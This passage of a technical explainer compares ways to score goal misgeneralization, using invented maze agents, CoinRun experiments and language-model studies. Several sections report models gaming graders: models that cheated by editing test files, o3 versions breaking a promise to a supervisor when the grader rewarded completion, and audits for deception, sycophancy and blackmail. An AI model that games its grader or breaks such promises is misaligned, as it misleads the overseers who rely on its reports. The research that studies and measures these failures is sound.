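| C, lost | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D, can't recognise moved cheese | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

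Unlike failure rate and regret, this score separates B from C. Researchers already apply the same kind of condition to software agents. *UndoBench* (2026) reports 2,880 paired trials in which agents carried out a task both normally and with an injected fault they had to recover from. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. They recovered in 39.03% of all faulted runs, but in 46.72% of those where the paired normal run had succeeded. The lower figure includes tasks that the agents could not do even without a fault.

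D gets the same score as B, and it may not be far-fetched. In the maze task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse receives the maze as a grid of ones and zeros, with a separate layer marking the cheese. If training never moves the cheese, that layer starts out the same in every level, and the network gets no practice responding to cheese anywhere else. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a mouse that couldn't quickly learn to respond to cheese in other places would have a capability failure.

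Another test is to wall off the corner and leave the cheese within reach. If the mouse now fetches the cheese more often than it would by wandering, it must be able to recognise it, so something else must explain why it ignored the cheese before. If the mouse still ignores the cheese, the test is inconclusive, because B may give it no reason to fetch cheese even when the corner is closed.

The choice of control also matters. If a tester picks a control with the cheese in the middle of the maze, B fails it and the search discards B as incompetent. Controls should come from the kind of level used in training, where the agent has shown it can succeed. Even then, the condition discards any agent that pursues a wrong goal clumsily.

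Chance is also a problem, because a search tries so many levels. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) cautions that a single failed item is an observation and not yet a diagnosis. If a mouse succeeds half the time in every level and gets four runs in each, it will pass all four in the control and fail all four in the test with probability 1/256. A search through 10,000 pairs would therefore produce about 39 perfect scores by luck alone. Rerunning the pairs that scored perfectly, with fresh random choices, would remove most of these lucky results.

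### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used matched grids to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The researchers gave the model each grid as text, with letters marking its position and the goal, and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten runs per grid. They stopped a run once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path.

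Their main measure was the share of moves that lay on a shortest path. It averaged 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the most maze-like. This is a good reason to match levels for difficulty, since moving the goal to a harder spot would lower the score even if the agent's aim had not changed.

The researchers then applied four transformations that leave difficulty unchanged: reflecting the grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping the start with the goal, and transposing it (exchanging rows and columns). Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in success rate or in the share of optimal moves. The p-values ranged from 0.179 to 0.949, and no effect size exceeded 0.11. A non-significant result does not prove that performance was the same on both versions, but a large bias towards one corner or direction would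 probably have shown up, as B's would have in the reflection test.

Arghal and colleagues next added a key. When the model needed the key to open a locked door in its way, it succeeded in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They conclude that the key was an effective distractor, and suggest that the model may have learned from text about games to associate keys with progress.

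Those two percentages are hard to interpret because the researchers report no chance rate for either. Suppose the goal lies directly to the right on an open grid, so that moving right is the only optimal move and the possible errors are up, down and left. If the key is above and to the left, two of those three moves bring the agent closer to it, so random errors would go towards the key 67% of the time. If the key is above and to the right, only one does, and the figure is 33%. In a corridor with the key at the dead end behind the agent, every step backwards goes towards the key. So 75% could be far above chance, close to it or below it, depending on the layouts.

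There were also few such moves, because the model chose optimally about 97% of the time. If its runs averaged ten moves, the 100 runs would contain only about 28 errors, and many of those were perhaps consecutive steps of the same detour. The 17% has a similar weakness, because the agent picks up the key automatically when it enters the key's square, and some runs might have crossed that square anyway. Running the same grids without the key and counting how often the agent enters the square where it was would give the missing comparison.

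In a third experiment, the grid had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If it were equally likely to take either path, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand sets of 100 independent runs. This is better evidence of attraction to the key, but the model may favour one path even without a key. The researchers ran matching grids without the key but do not report how often the model took the same path.

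Even a real attraction might not be a goal left over from training. The prompt for these experiments explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must pick up a key before opening a door. Some detours may come from misreading those instructions, which would be a failure of skill.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for errors of perception. They trained a small neural network to reconstruct, from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, the map the model seemed to be working from. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An agent that makes such moves may be pursuing the intended goal but be mistaken about where things are. The figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance, because a wrong move can happen to be right on a slightly different map. The model also may not use the map that researchers can reconstruct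 from its activity. Altering the activity in one layer at a time did not change the model's chosen move in any of 456 attempts, although altering all layers together did.

### Performance against measured ability

Matched levels ask whether an agent can do one closely related task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure an agent's abilities separately, predict how well it would do a larger task if it used them fully, and compare the prediction with what it does. Their score is

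$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{V_{\text{agent}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{able}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's average return, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from acting at random, and $V_{\text{able}}$ is the best average return that a policy with the agent's measured abilities could get. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 suggests that the testers underestimated its abilities.

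The tasks involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest, Information Gathering, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find out how well the model can measure, the researchers give it a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate a model that measures equally well in the larger task:

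1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's results in the estimation task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
4. Pick two blocks at random for the baseline.

They repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17 cm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's measuring ability predicts 16.8 cm and its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. Its regret is 0.8 cm, of which 0.2 cm comes from limited ability and 0.6 cm from ability it had but did not use.

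The other tasks combine more skills. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights and must divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it must also build the towers, while random actions replace 20% of its own and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The Combined task also hides the heights, so the model has to measure the blocks first. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs per setting.

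Most models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task were small enough to be noise. The clearest pattern was that every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor arrangement anyway. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model.

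The ratio would make a bad fitness function without a safeguard. Suppose a mouse moving at random gets the cheese 10% of the time. If B's measured skills predict 95% success and it gets the cheese 5% of the time, its score is about −0.06. If C's skills predict only 12% and it also succeeds 5% of the time, its score is −2.5, because the denominator is nearly zero. A search for low scores would therefore choose C, the lost mouse. The plain difference between predicted and actual success works better, at 0.90 for B and 0.07 for C.

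### Reasons for a shortfall

Everitt and colleagues interpret a shortfall as a lack of drive towards the given goal, but it could have other causes. A model may be good at every part of a task and bad at seeing how the parts fit together. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement of towers might not be the best. Models may also do worse because the conversation has grown long. The researchers tested the Gemini models on the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the full task, so length does not fully explain the shortfall, at least for those models.

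A more direct check is to give the model the results of a skill it may lack. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text, comparing their performance on a task when they are given correct answers to the preliminary steps, false answers, or none. The block tasks allow a rough version of this comparison, because Plan and Execute is the Combined task with the heights supplied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on Plan and Execute. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had trouble with more than measuring. They could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

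Low effort is harder to separate from another goal. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities predicted. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which works against careful measuring. A model that stops after one measurement could be making little effort to build the tower, or it could be competently pursuing brevity. Letting it take ten measurements with a single action would help distinguish these explanations. If its towers then matched its measured ability, avoiding extra steps had probably limited its earlier performance.

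The measured abilities can be wrong too. A model that makes equally little effort on the subtasks will appear less able than it is, and its shortfall will shrink or vanish. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less drive than long ones, which fits their results but may not hold for every agent.

A mouse's route gives some of the missing evidence. A mouse that makes little effort should move slowly or stop, and one that lacks a skill should get stuck or wander. B, however, walks quickly to the corner.

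## Scoring success on a named candidate goal

A candidate goal is an investigator's guess about what an agent is pursuing. If the investigator suspects that mouse B is heading for the corner, for example, a search can count how often it gets there. The most direct score for competent pursuit of a wrong goal combines how much the agent loses on the intended goal with how well it does on the candidate goal.

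### Regret multiplied by success

One way to combine the two measurements is to multiply them:

$$S(\theta) = G^{R}(\pi;\theta) \times \max\bigl(0,\; q(\theta) - b(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $G^{R}$ is regret on the intended goal, q(θ) is the share of runs in which the agent achieves the candidate goal in level θ, and b(θ) is the share in which it would do so by accident. The formula is an illustration, not an established measure. With b set at 0.05, the three invented mice score as follows.

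| Agent (invented) | Regret | Corner first | Above baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seeks the cheese | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| B, seeks the corner | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| C, lost | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

C misses the cheese as often as B does, but it reaches the corner barely more often than chance, so its score is close to zero. No control level is needed, because reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze in 94 runs out of 100 already takes skill.

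Mouse D, which navigates well but cannot recognise cheese outside the corner, is a harder case. If D wanders when it sees no cheese, it scores about the same as C. If it goes to the corner, it scores about the same as B, and the score doesn't show whether D would have preferred the cheese if it had recognised it.

### Levels that mislead the score

Instead of multiplying, a search could use a simpler score that subtracts the agent's success on the intended goal from its success on the candidate goal. It could also use a pair of thresholds, accepting a level if, say, regret and success on the candidate goal are both at least 0.5. All three options separate B from C in the original level. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows some levels where they go wrong. The product uses a fixed baseline of 0.05.

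| Case (invented) | Intended goal | Candidate goal | Regret | Product | Difference | Passes both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner beside the start, mouse C | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.68 | yes |
| Cheese walled off, mouse A | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | no |
| A mouse that picks cheese or corner equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | yes |
| Key near the start, chest far away, a clumsy chest-seeker | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 | yes |

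When the corner is beside the start, a lost mouse will often stumble into it, and all three scores count this as skill. A search that can move the starting square will tend to produce such levels. Measuring the baseline separately in each level, for example by running a mouse that moves at random, fixes this. If the random mouse reaches the corner in 70% of runs in a level, C's product there falls to zero and B's can't exceed 0.30. The search will then favour levels where the corner is far away and hard to reach by luck.

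When the cheese is walled off, only the difference gives a misleading score. Mouse A can't reach the cheese, roams until it happens on the corner, and scores 0.60. The difference is also zero both for a mouse that reaches the cheese in half its runs and the corner in the other half, and for a mouse that never reaches either, although the first is plainly more interesting.

Thresholds give a search as little guidance as any other pass-or-fail result, so they are better suited to counting discoveries at the end.

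The last row is the most troublesome, because picking up a key is a useful step towards opening a chest. An agent that seeks chests but gets lost on the way will collect the key, fail to open the chest, and look like an agent that values keys for themselves. The baseline in this level should therefore be the success that an agent with the same abilities would have on the candidate goal while pursuing the intended one, rather than the success of a random mover. Everitt and colleagues' method of measuring skills separately and simulating an agent that has them could supply this figure, though this would take extra work. A chest-seeker as clumsy as the one in the table would also pick up the key in 95% of runs, which would reduce the product to zero.

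### Skipped coins and accidental ones

Langosco and colleagues used the parts of this score to sort failures in CoinRun, the platform game in which agents ran past the coin. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin but still reached the end. Goal misgeneralization therefore requires both parts of the product to occur in the same run, which is stricter than multiplying two averages.

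However, they counted deaths and stuck agents in levels like those used in training, but counted skipped coins in levels where the coin could be anywhere. The first count is therefore evidence of general skill, but it doesn't show how often an agent died because the coin was in an unusual place. A search would need both counts from the same level.

An agent that simply runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end misgeneralized less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would. Perhaps the coin attracted them slightly, or perhaps they died before reaching the end in some runs. Either way, the baseline is a reason not to say that these agents ignored the coin completely. A similar baseline would have made the useless-key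 experiment easier to interpret.

### Checking the proxy return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly checked whether the mice in their maze tasks still did well in non-distinguishing levels, to support their conclusion that the mice had misgeneralized. In the two cheese tasks, every training method passed this test with every mixture of levels. In Keys and Chests, all the mice passed except those trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, which had never seen the opposite arrangement.

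For these two tasks, they then ran the mice in distinguishing levels and scored them with a proxy reward of 1 for reaching the corner or the dish. They had never used this reward in training. The proxy returns followed the same pattern as the intended returns across training conditions, which suggests that the mice that missed the cheese were still capable of pursuing the proxy.

The check is more convincing for the dish than for the corner. Reaching the dish ends a run, so a mouse that gets there first cannot also collect the cheese. The run continues after a mouse reaches the corner, so it could go on to the cheese and earn both rewards, with little loss from discounting. High proxy return is therefore evidence of a wrong goal only when the intended return is low. Mice trained entirely on distinguishing levels are a natural baseline, because they have little reason to visit the corner except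 by accident or on the way to the cheese.

Keys and Chests has no clean proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, which defines a different goal for each value of η between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, a key is worth nine times as much as a chest. If η is 0.9, a chest is worth nine times as much as a key, and the goal may call for much the same behaviour as the intended one. Even an agent that cares only about chests should sometimes make a short detour for an extra key so that it can open later chests sooner.

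The researchers recorded the average number of keys a mouse was carrying instead of choosing a value for η. The distinguishing levels have three chests, so a mouse with more than three keys is probably putting too much weight on collecting them. This partly avoids the useful-step problem, because a fourth key doesn't help open three chests. But some keys may lie on the route to a chest, and a mouse that picks up four keys and then gets stuck will carry all four until time runs out. Its high key count could then be misread as a preference for keys.

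Counting can also miss a preference. In the earlier version of this task, Langosco and colleagues saw agents go out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent was distracted by the keys in its own inventory, shown in the top right of the screen, and spent the rest of the run trying to reach them. Those keys cannot be collected, so the attempt adds nothing to the key count, even though it fits the candidate goal very well.

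In these experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by estimated regret alone and measured proxy return afterwards. Their results show that measuring proxy return helps to explain failures found by a search for regret. They do not show how a search guided by the product from the start would behave. Such a search would probably find flaws in the baseline quickly, for the same reason that ACCEL exploited flaws in the regret estimate.

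### Telling rival candidates apart

A high score for one candidate goal doesn't rule out others that predict the same behaviour. A CoinRun level ends at a tall wall, and in training the coin was beside it. An agent that goes right and one that goes to the wall will finish in the same place in most levels, so the product gives both candidates the same score.

To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stay beside it or return after passing through, while an agent that just goes right should keep going. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and carried on to the right, so the true rate of exceptions is probably below about 3%.

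The result is slightly less decisive because each training run ended when the agent touched the coin. An agent could therefore have learned to run at the wall without learning to stop there. That might explain overshooting, but an agent attracted to the wall should still have turned back at least sometimes.

The same agent was trained with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward, and the critic provided evidence for the rival candidate. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. When the wall was permeable, the predictions peaked while the agent was just to the left of it, but the agent kept going. Someone who chose the candidate goal based on the critic would therefore have named the wall, and the agent's behaviour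 would have contradicted that choice.

A second test checked whether an agent pursued colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a maze containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. They left out cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, because those would count as choosing the line whatever the agent was pursuing.

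As described, this exclusion does not cover the reverse case, in which the gem lies on the only route to the line. An agent seeking the line would then be counted as choosing the gem. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the gem would have to block the way to the line in about 78% of the mazes for an agent with no preference to reach 89%.

This test also shows that regret can depend on a decision that nobody made in training. The training reward was for a yellow line, which does not settle whether a yellow gem or a red line is the better substitute. Going to the gem has high regret if the designers meant lines, but none if they meant yellow things. A search needs that decision to compute the first factor of the product, but it can measure success on each candidate goal without it.

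### A language model and its grader

One candidate goal for a language model is to get high scores from the grader, the automated process that marks its answers in training. A model with this goal will behave identically to one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two models by making their goals require different answers.

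They worked with harmless choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, according to which the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If $r_1$ is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy and $r_2$ the rate in the second, the grader's influence is

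$$\text{gap} = r_1 - r_2$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The two styles exclude each other, so each success on the candidate goal is a failure on the other goal, and one number can replace the product. Lack of skill is also a poor explanation for the choice, because a capable model can write in either style. The researchers discarded garbled answers and those with no valid solution, which excludes most breakdowns from the measurement.

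They had first taught models the preference of only one party, but the models tended to assume that other parties agreed. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that European law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. Likewise, a model that writes what the grader likes may be trying to serve users, assuming they want the same thing. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules out that explanation.

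The researchers used training documents because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt, or recognise it as a test. Prompts can still produce striking examples. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a model that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number alongside a stray block of text indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

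To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version had gaps in favour of the party it had been trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap against users on comprehensions was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, though, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean in that direction.

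They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so the measurement detected something broader than a habit of editing tests.

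The most worrying result is about honesty. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers taught one copy of each version that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse.

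| Version of o3 | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than that version did before it read any documents. The researchers suspect the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The raw rate of broken promises would have mixed this effect with the grader's influence, but comparing the two copies largely removes the effect of the documents' general focus on honesty.

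For the style choices, they mostly report the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

Comparing odds keeps the effect visible even when a habit is already very rare or very common. A rise from 1% to 10% is only 9 points, but it multiplies the odds by 11, as does a rise from 50% to about 92%. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions of o3, while gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little.

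A small gap is harder to interpret. The model may be indifferent to the grader, or it may not have recalled the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and on a new model they could not be sure which explanation was right. The gap is also relative, so it can show that the grader outweighs users, but something left out of the comparison, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could outweigh both.

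### Scoring transcripts against named misbehaviours

Automated auditing tools test language models for named candidate goals on a larger scale. The open-source tool Petri uses three models. An auditor invents a scenario from a short instruction and plays the user, a target responds, and a judge scores the transcript for traits such as deception or sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has 38 built-in traits. The judge scores each from 1 to 10 and cites particular messages in a written justification.

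These scores resemble the second factor of the product, but most of them measure a kind of behaviour instead of success at a goal. A model could delete a user's files because it misread a request or because it was trying to hide a mistake, and a judge might call both concerning. Petri lets researchers write their own traits, so they could separately score damage to the user's task, success at hiding the mistake, and understanding of the request. A deletion caused by misreading would then score high only on damage.

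Low scores can also mislead. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes trying to make scenarios more realistic, partly by placing opportunities for misbehaviour later in conversations and surrounding them with mundane material. Several models then showed less unprompted initiative, meaning drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunities. A model that doesn't notice a chance to misbehave gets the same low score as one that notices and declines. Testing whether the model understood its situation would help to separate the two cases, much as a control level shows whether a mouse can navigate.

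To compare models, Anthropic ran each one through 181 instructions with two different auditors, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. It cautions that the average scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they also depend on how many of the instructions could plausibly bring out a given trait.

Another tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), is now part of Petri and tests for one behaviour at a time. A researcher specifies the behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios for it and measures how often and how severely it occurs. *Bloom* reports that the scores reliably separate ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. One of the tool's main measures is the elicitation rate, which Anthropic defines as the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10. A model that scores 6 in every run has a rate of zero, while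 one that scores 7 once and 1 in nine other runs has a rate of 10%. The tool also reports the average score, which would be higher for the first model.

The definition of the behaviour matters as much as the arithmetic. Thomson built a tool that automates research on evaluations and used it to examine a test of whether models resort to blackmail. The test's scorers counted an attempt only if the model mentioned its leverage directly in an email to the victim, so they missed attempts that took another form. A maze search has the same problem if it counts only arrivals at the exact corner square. A mouse that walks quickly to the square next to the corner in every run and stops there would score zero.

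## Comparing a goal-seeking explanation with a mechanical one

A score for success on a candidate goal is only useful if someone has named the right goal. A less demanding approach is to list many possible goals and test whether they predict the behaviour better than mechanical rules such as "go straight on, and turn right at a wall". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a method for making this comparison, and Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on it.

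### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by what they seem to want. A falling stone is easier to predict with physics, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to predict from its goal, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than the huge list of numbers needed to describe its network mechanically. A thermostat is borderline because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

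Orseau and colleagues call a system an agent when they describe it by a goal, and a device when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into actions. To compare the two descriptions of a mouse, they calculate how well each predicts a trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

1. List the possible goals and give each a weight, called its prior, for how plausible it is before the run. The weights add up to 1.
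2. For each goal, calculate the probability that a mouse pursuing it would produce this trajectory.
3. Average these probabilities using the weights. The result is the agent mixture.
4. Do the same with a list of mechanical rules to get the device mixture.

In the notation of Langosco and colleagues, with τ for the trajectory, R for a goal, d for a rule and η for the priors, the two mixtures are

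$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Real mice make mistakes, so step 2 assumes that a goal-seeker takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation then averages over every ε from 0 to 1, so a clumsy goal-seeker can still count as an agent.

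Bayes' rule says how far the trajectory should shift belief from one description to the other. Orseau and colleagues start by giving each a probability of one half. After the run, each description's share is proportional to the probability it gave to what happened:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

If the agent mixture gives the trajectory a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the device mixture gives it 1 in 9,000, the probability that the system is an agent rises from 50% to 90%.

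Whole trajectories have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with negative logarithms, where a smaller number means a better prediction. The evidence for "agent" is the device mixture's number minus the agent mixture's:

$$E(\tau) = \ln p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) - \ln p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Zero means that the two descriptions predict equally well, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of "agent" by about 2.7.

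Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered by hand through a grid containing four coloured balloons, the only possible goals. The mechanical rules could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The evidence for "agent" was 6.85 when the triangle went straight to a balloon and about −19.5 when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The method also clearly classified the triangle as a device when it turned at each wall, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. A hundred random moves fitted both descriptions badly, and the probability of "agent" was 8%.

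### The definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if two conditions hold in the test environment: its reward is low, and on average over its trajectories

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The second condition excludes policies that merely break down. In slides about the paper, Langosco and colleagues summarize the danger as "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal". Nobody has to name the goal beforehand, as long as it is on the list. Applying Bayes' rule again, this time among the goals, shows which ones best explain the run. For the invented mouse B, the corner should rank near the top.

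Low reward is a weaker condition than high regret. Suppose the cheese is walled off, and mouse A goes to the reachable square nearest the cheese and waits there. Its reward is zero and its route looks goal-directed, so this counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition, even though no mouse could have done better. Requiring high regret would exclude this case, and so would the stricter definition from Shah and colleagues, which requires that the agent still be capable of the intended goal. They also wanted a definition that applies outside reinforcement learning, since one of their cases is a language model that learned its task from ten examples in a prompt.

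A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), drops the device mixture and requires a single alternative reward function that the policy behaves as if it were maximizing in both the training and the test environments. Including training is useful because Langosco and colleagues' definition covers only test runs. But without some limit on the alternative reward, the requirement is too easy to meet. A reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes would make any deterministic policy a perfect maximizer, including one that walks into a wall forever.

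### Four constructed policies

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a 20 × 20 grid with walls. Every accessible square was a possible goal, and all had equal weight. As before, the rules could use only the last move and the kind of cell in front. Orseau, an author of both papers, ran the calculation on four types of trajectory.

| Constructed policy | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Evidence for "agent" | Reaches the intended goal? |
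|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: walks to the usual square, where the goal is | 5.7 | 20.8 | 15.1 | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization: walks to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 15.9 | No |
| Capability failure: moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | −3 | Only if it stumbles on its memorized path |
| Robust: walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 20 | Yes |

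For the misgeneralizing policy, the evidence is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the agent mixture gave its trajectory a probability about 8 million times as high as the device mixture did. For the capability failure, the evidence is 69 − 72 = −3, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of "device". (The paper prints a probability of 0.067 for "agent", which implies a gap closer to 2.6, so the 72 and 69 are probably rounded.)

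The robust policy has the most evidence, at 20, so a search that maximized this evidence alone would select levels where the mouse does what its designers want. The low-reward condition removes those levels, and only the misgeneralizing policy of the four meets the definition.

These results show less than they may seem to, because the researchers wrote the trajectories themselves instead of taking them from a trained network, and did not use a search to find the levels. Three of the policies are built to take shortest paths. The fourth moves in a uniformly random direction for 50 steps, unless it crosses the memorized path and follows it to the goal.

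The capability failure is also an unusually easy case. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, which is almost exactly the device mixture's figure. The device mixture therefore predicted the moves about as well as random guessing would. It scored better because the agent mixture did slightly worse, not because it had found a rule the policy was following. The experiment did not include the more orderly failures that trained agents often show, such as getting stuck or pacing back and forth.

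### Turning the definition into a score

A search could multiply regret by the average evidence and count negative evidence as zero:

$$S(\theta) = G^{R}(\pi;\theta) \times \max\bigl(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[E(\tau)]\bigr)$$

This formula is again only an illustration. If the misgeneralizing policy and the capability failure each have a regret of 1, and the robust policy has a regret of 0, the misgeneralizing policy scores 15.9 and the other two score 0. Like the product of regret and success on a candidate goal, this score separates B from C, but the investigator does not have to choose one goal to test.

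However, the evidence tends to grow with the length of the route. Orseau and colleagues' triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, yet the evidence for "agent" was 11.49, compared with 6.85 when it went straight to another balloon. They attribute this to how hard the distant balloon was to reach. The mechanical rules can make many more wrong predictions on a long, winding route, and those errors can outweigh the triangle's wasted steps. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note the same tendency in their own measure, which uses random behaviour as the comparison. A search that maximized the evidence would favour large mazes with distant corners, even if a small maze showed the wrong goal more clearly.

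Using the probability of "agent" instead would not help much. The paper reports 0.9999 for all three goal-directed policies in the gridworld, so a search would have almost no differences in score to guide it. Dividing the evidence by the number of steps is another option, but it loses some of the advantage of long runs, which provide better evidence than short ones.

### "Always go right"

The same behaviour can fit both a simple rule and a simple goal. Suppose a mouse walks 20 steps to the right along a corridor and reaches the dead end. It may be seeking the end of the corridor, or it may just be repeating its last move whenever the way ahead is clear.

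Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, the device mixture gives this run a probability of 1/1,771. A mouse that seeks the dead end, averaged over all values of ε, produces it with probability 1/21. That has to be multiplied by the prior weight of the dead end as a goal. (The other goals add almost nothing.)

| Possible goals | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
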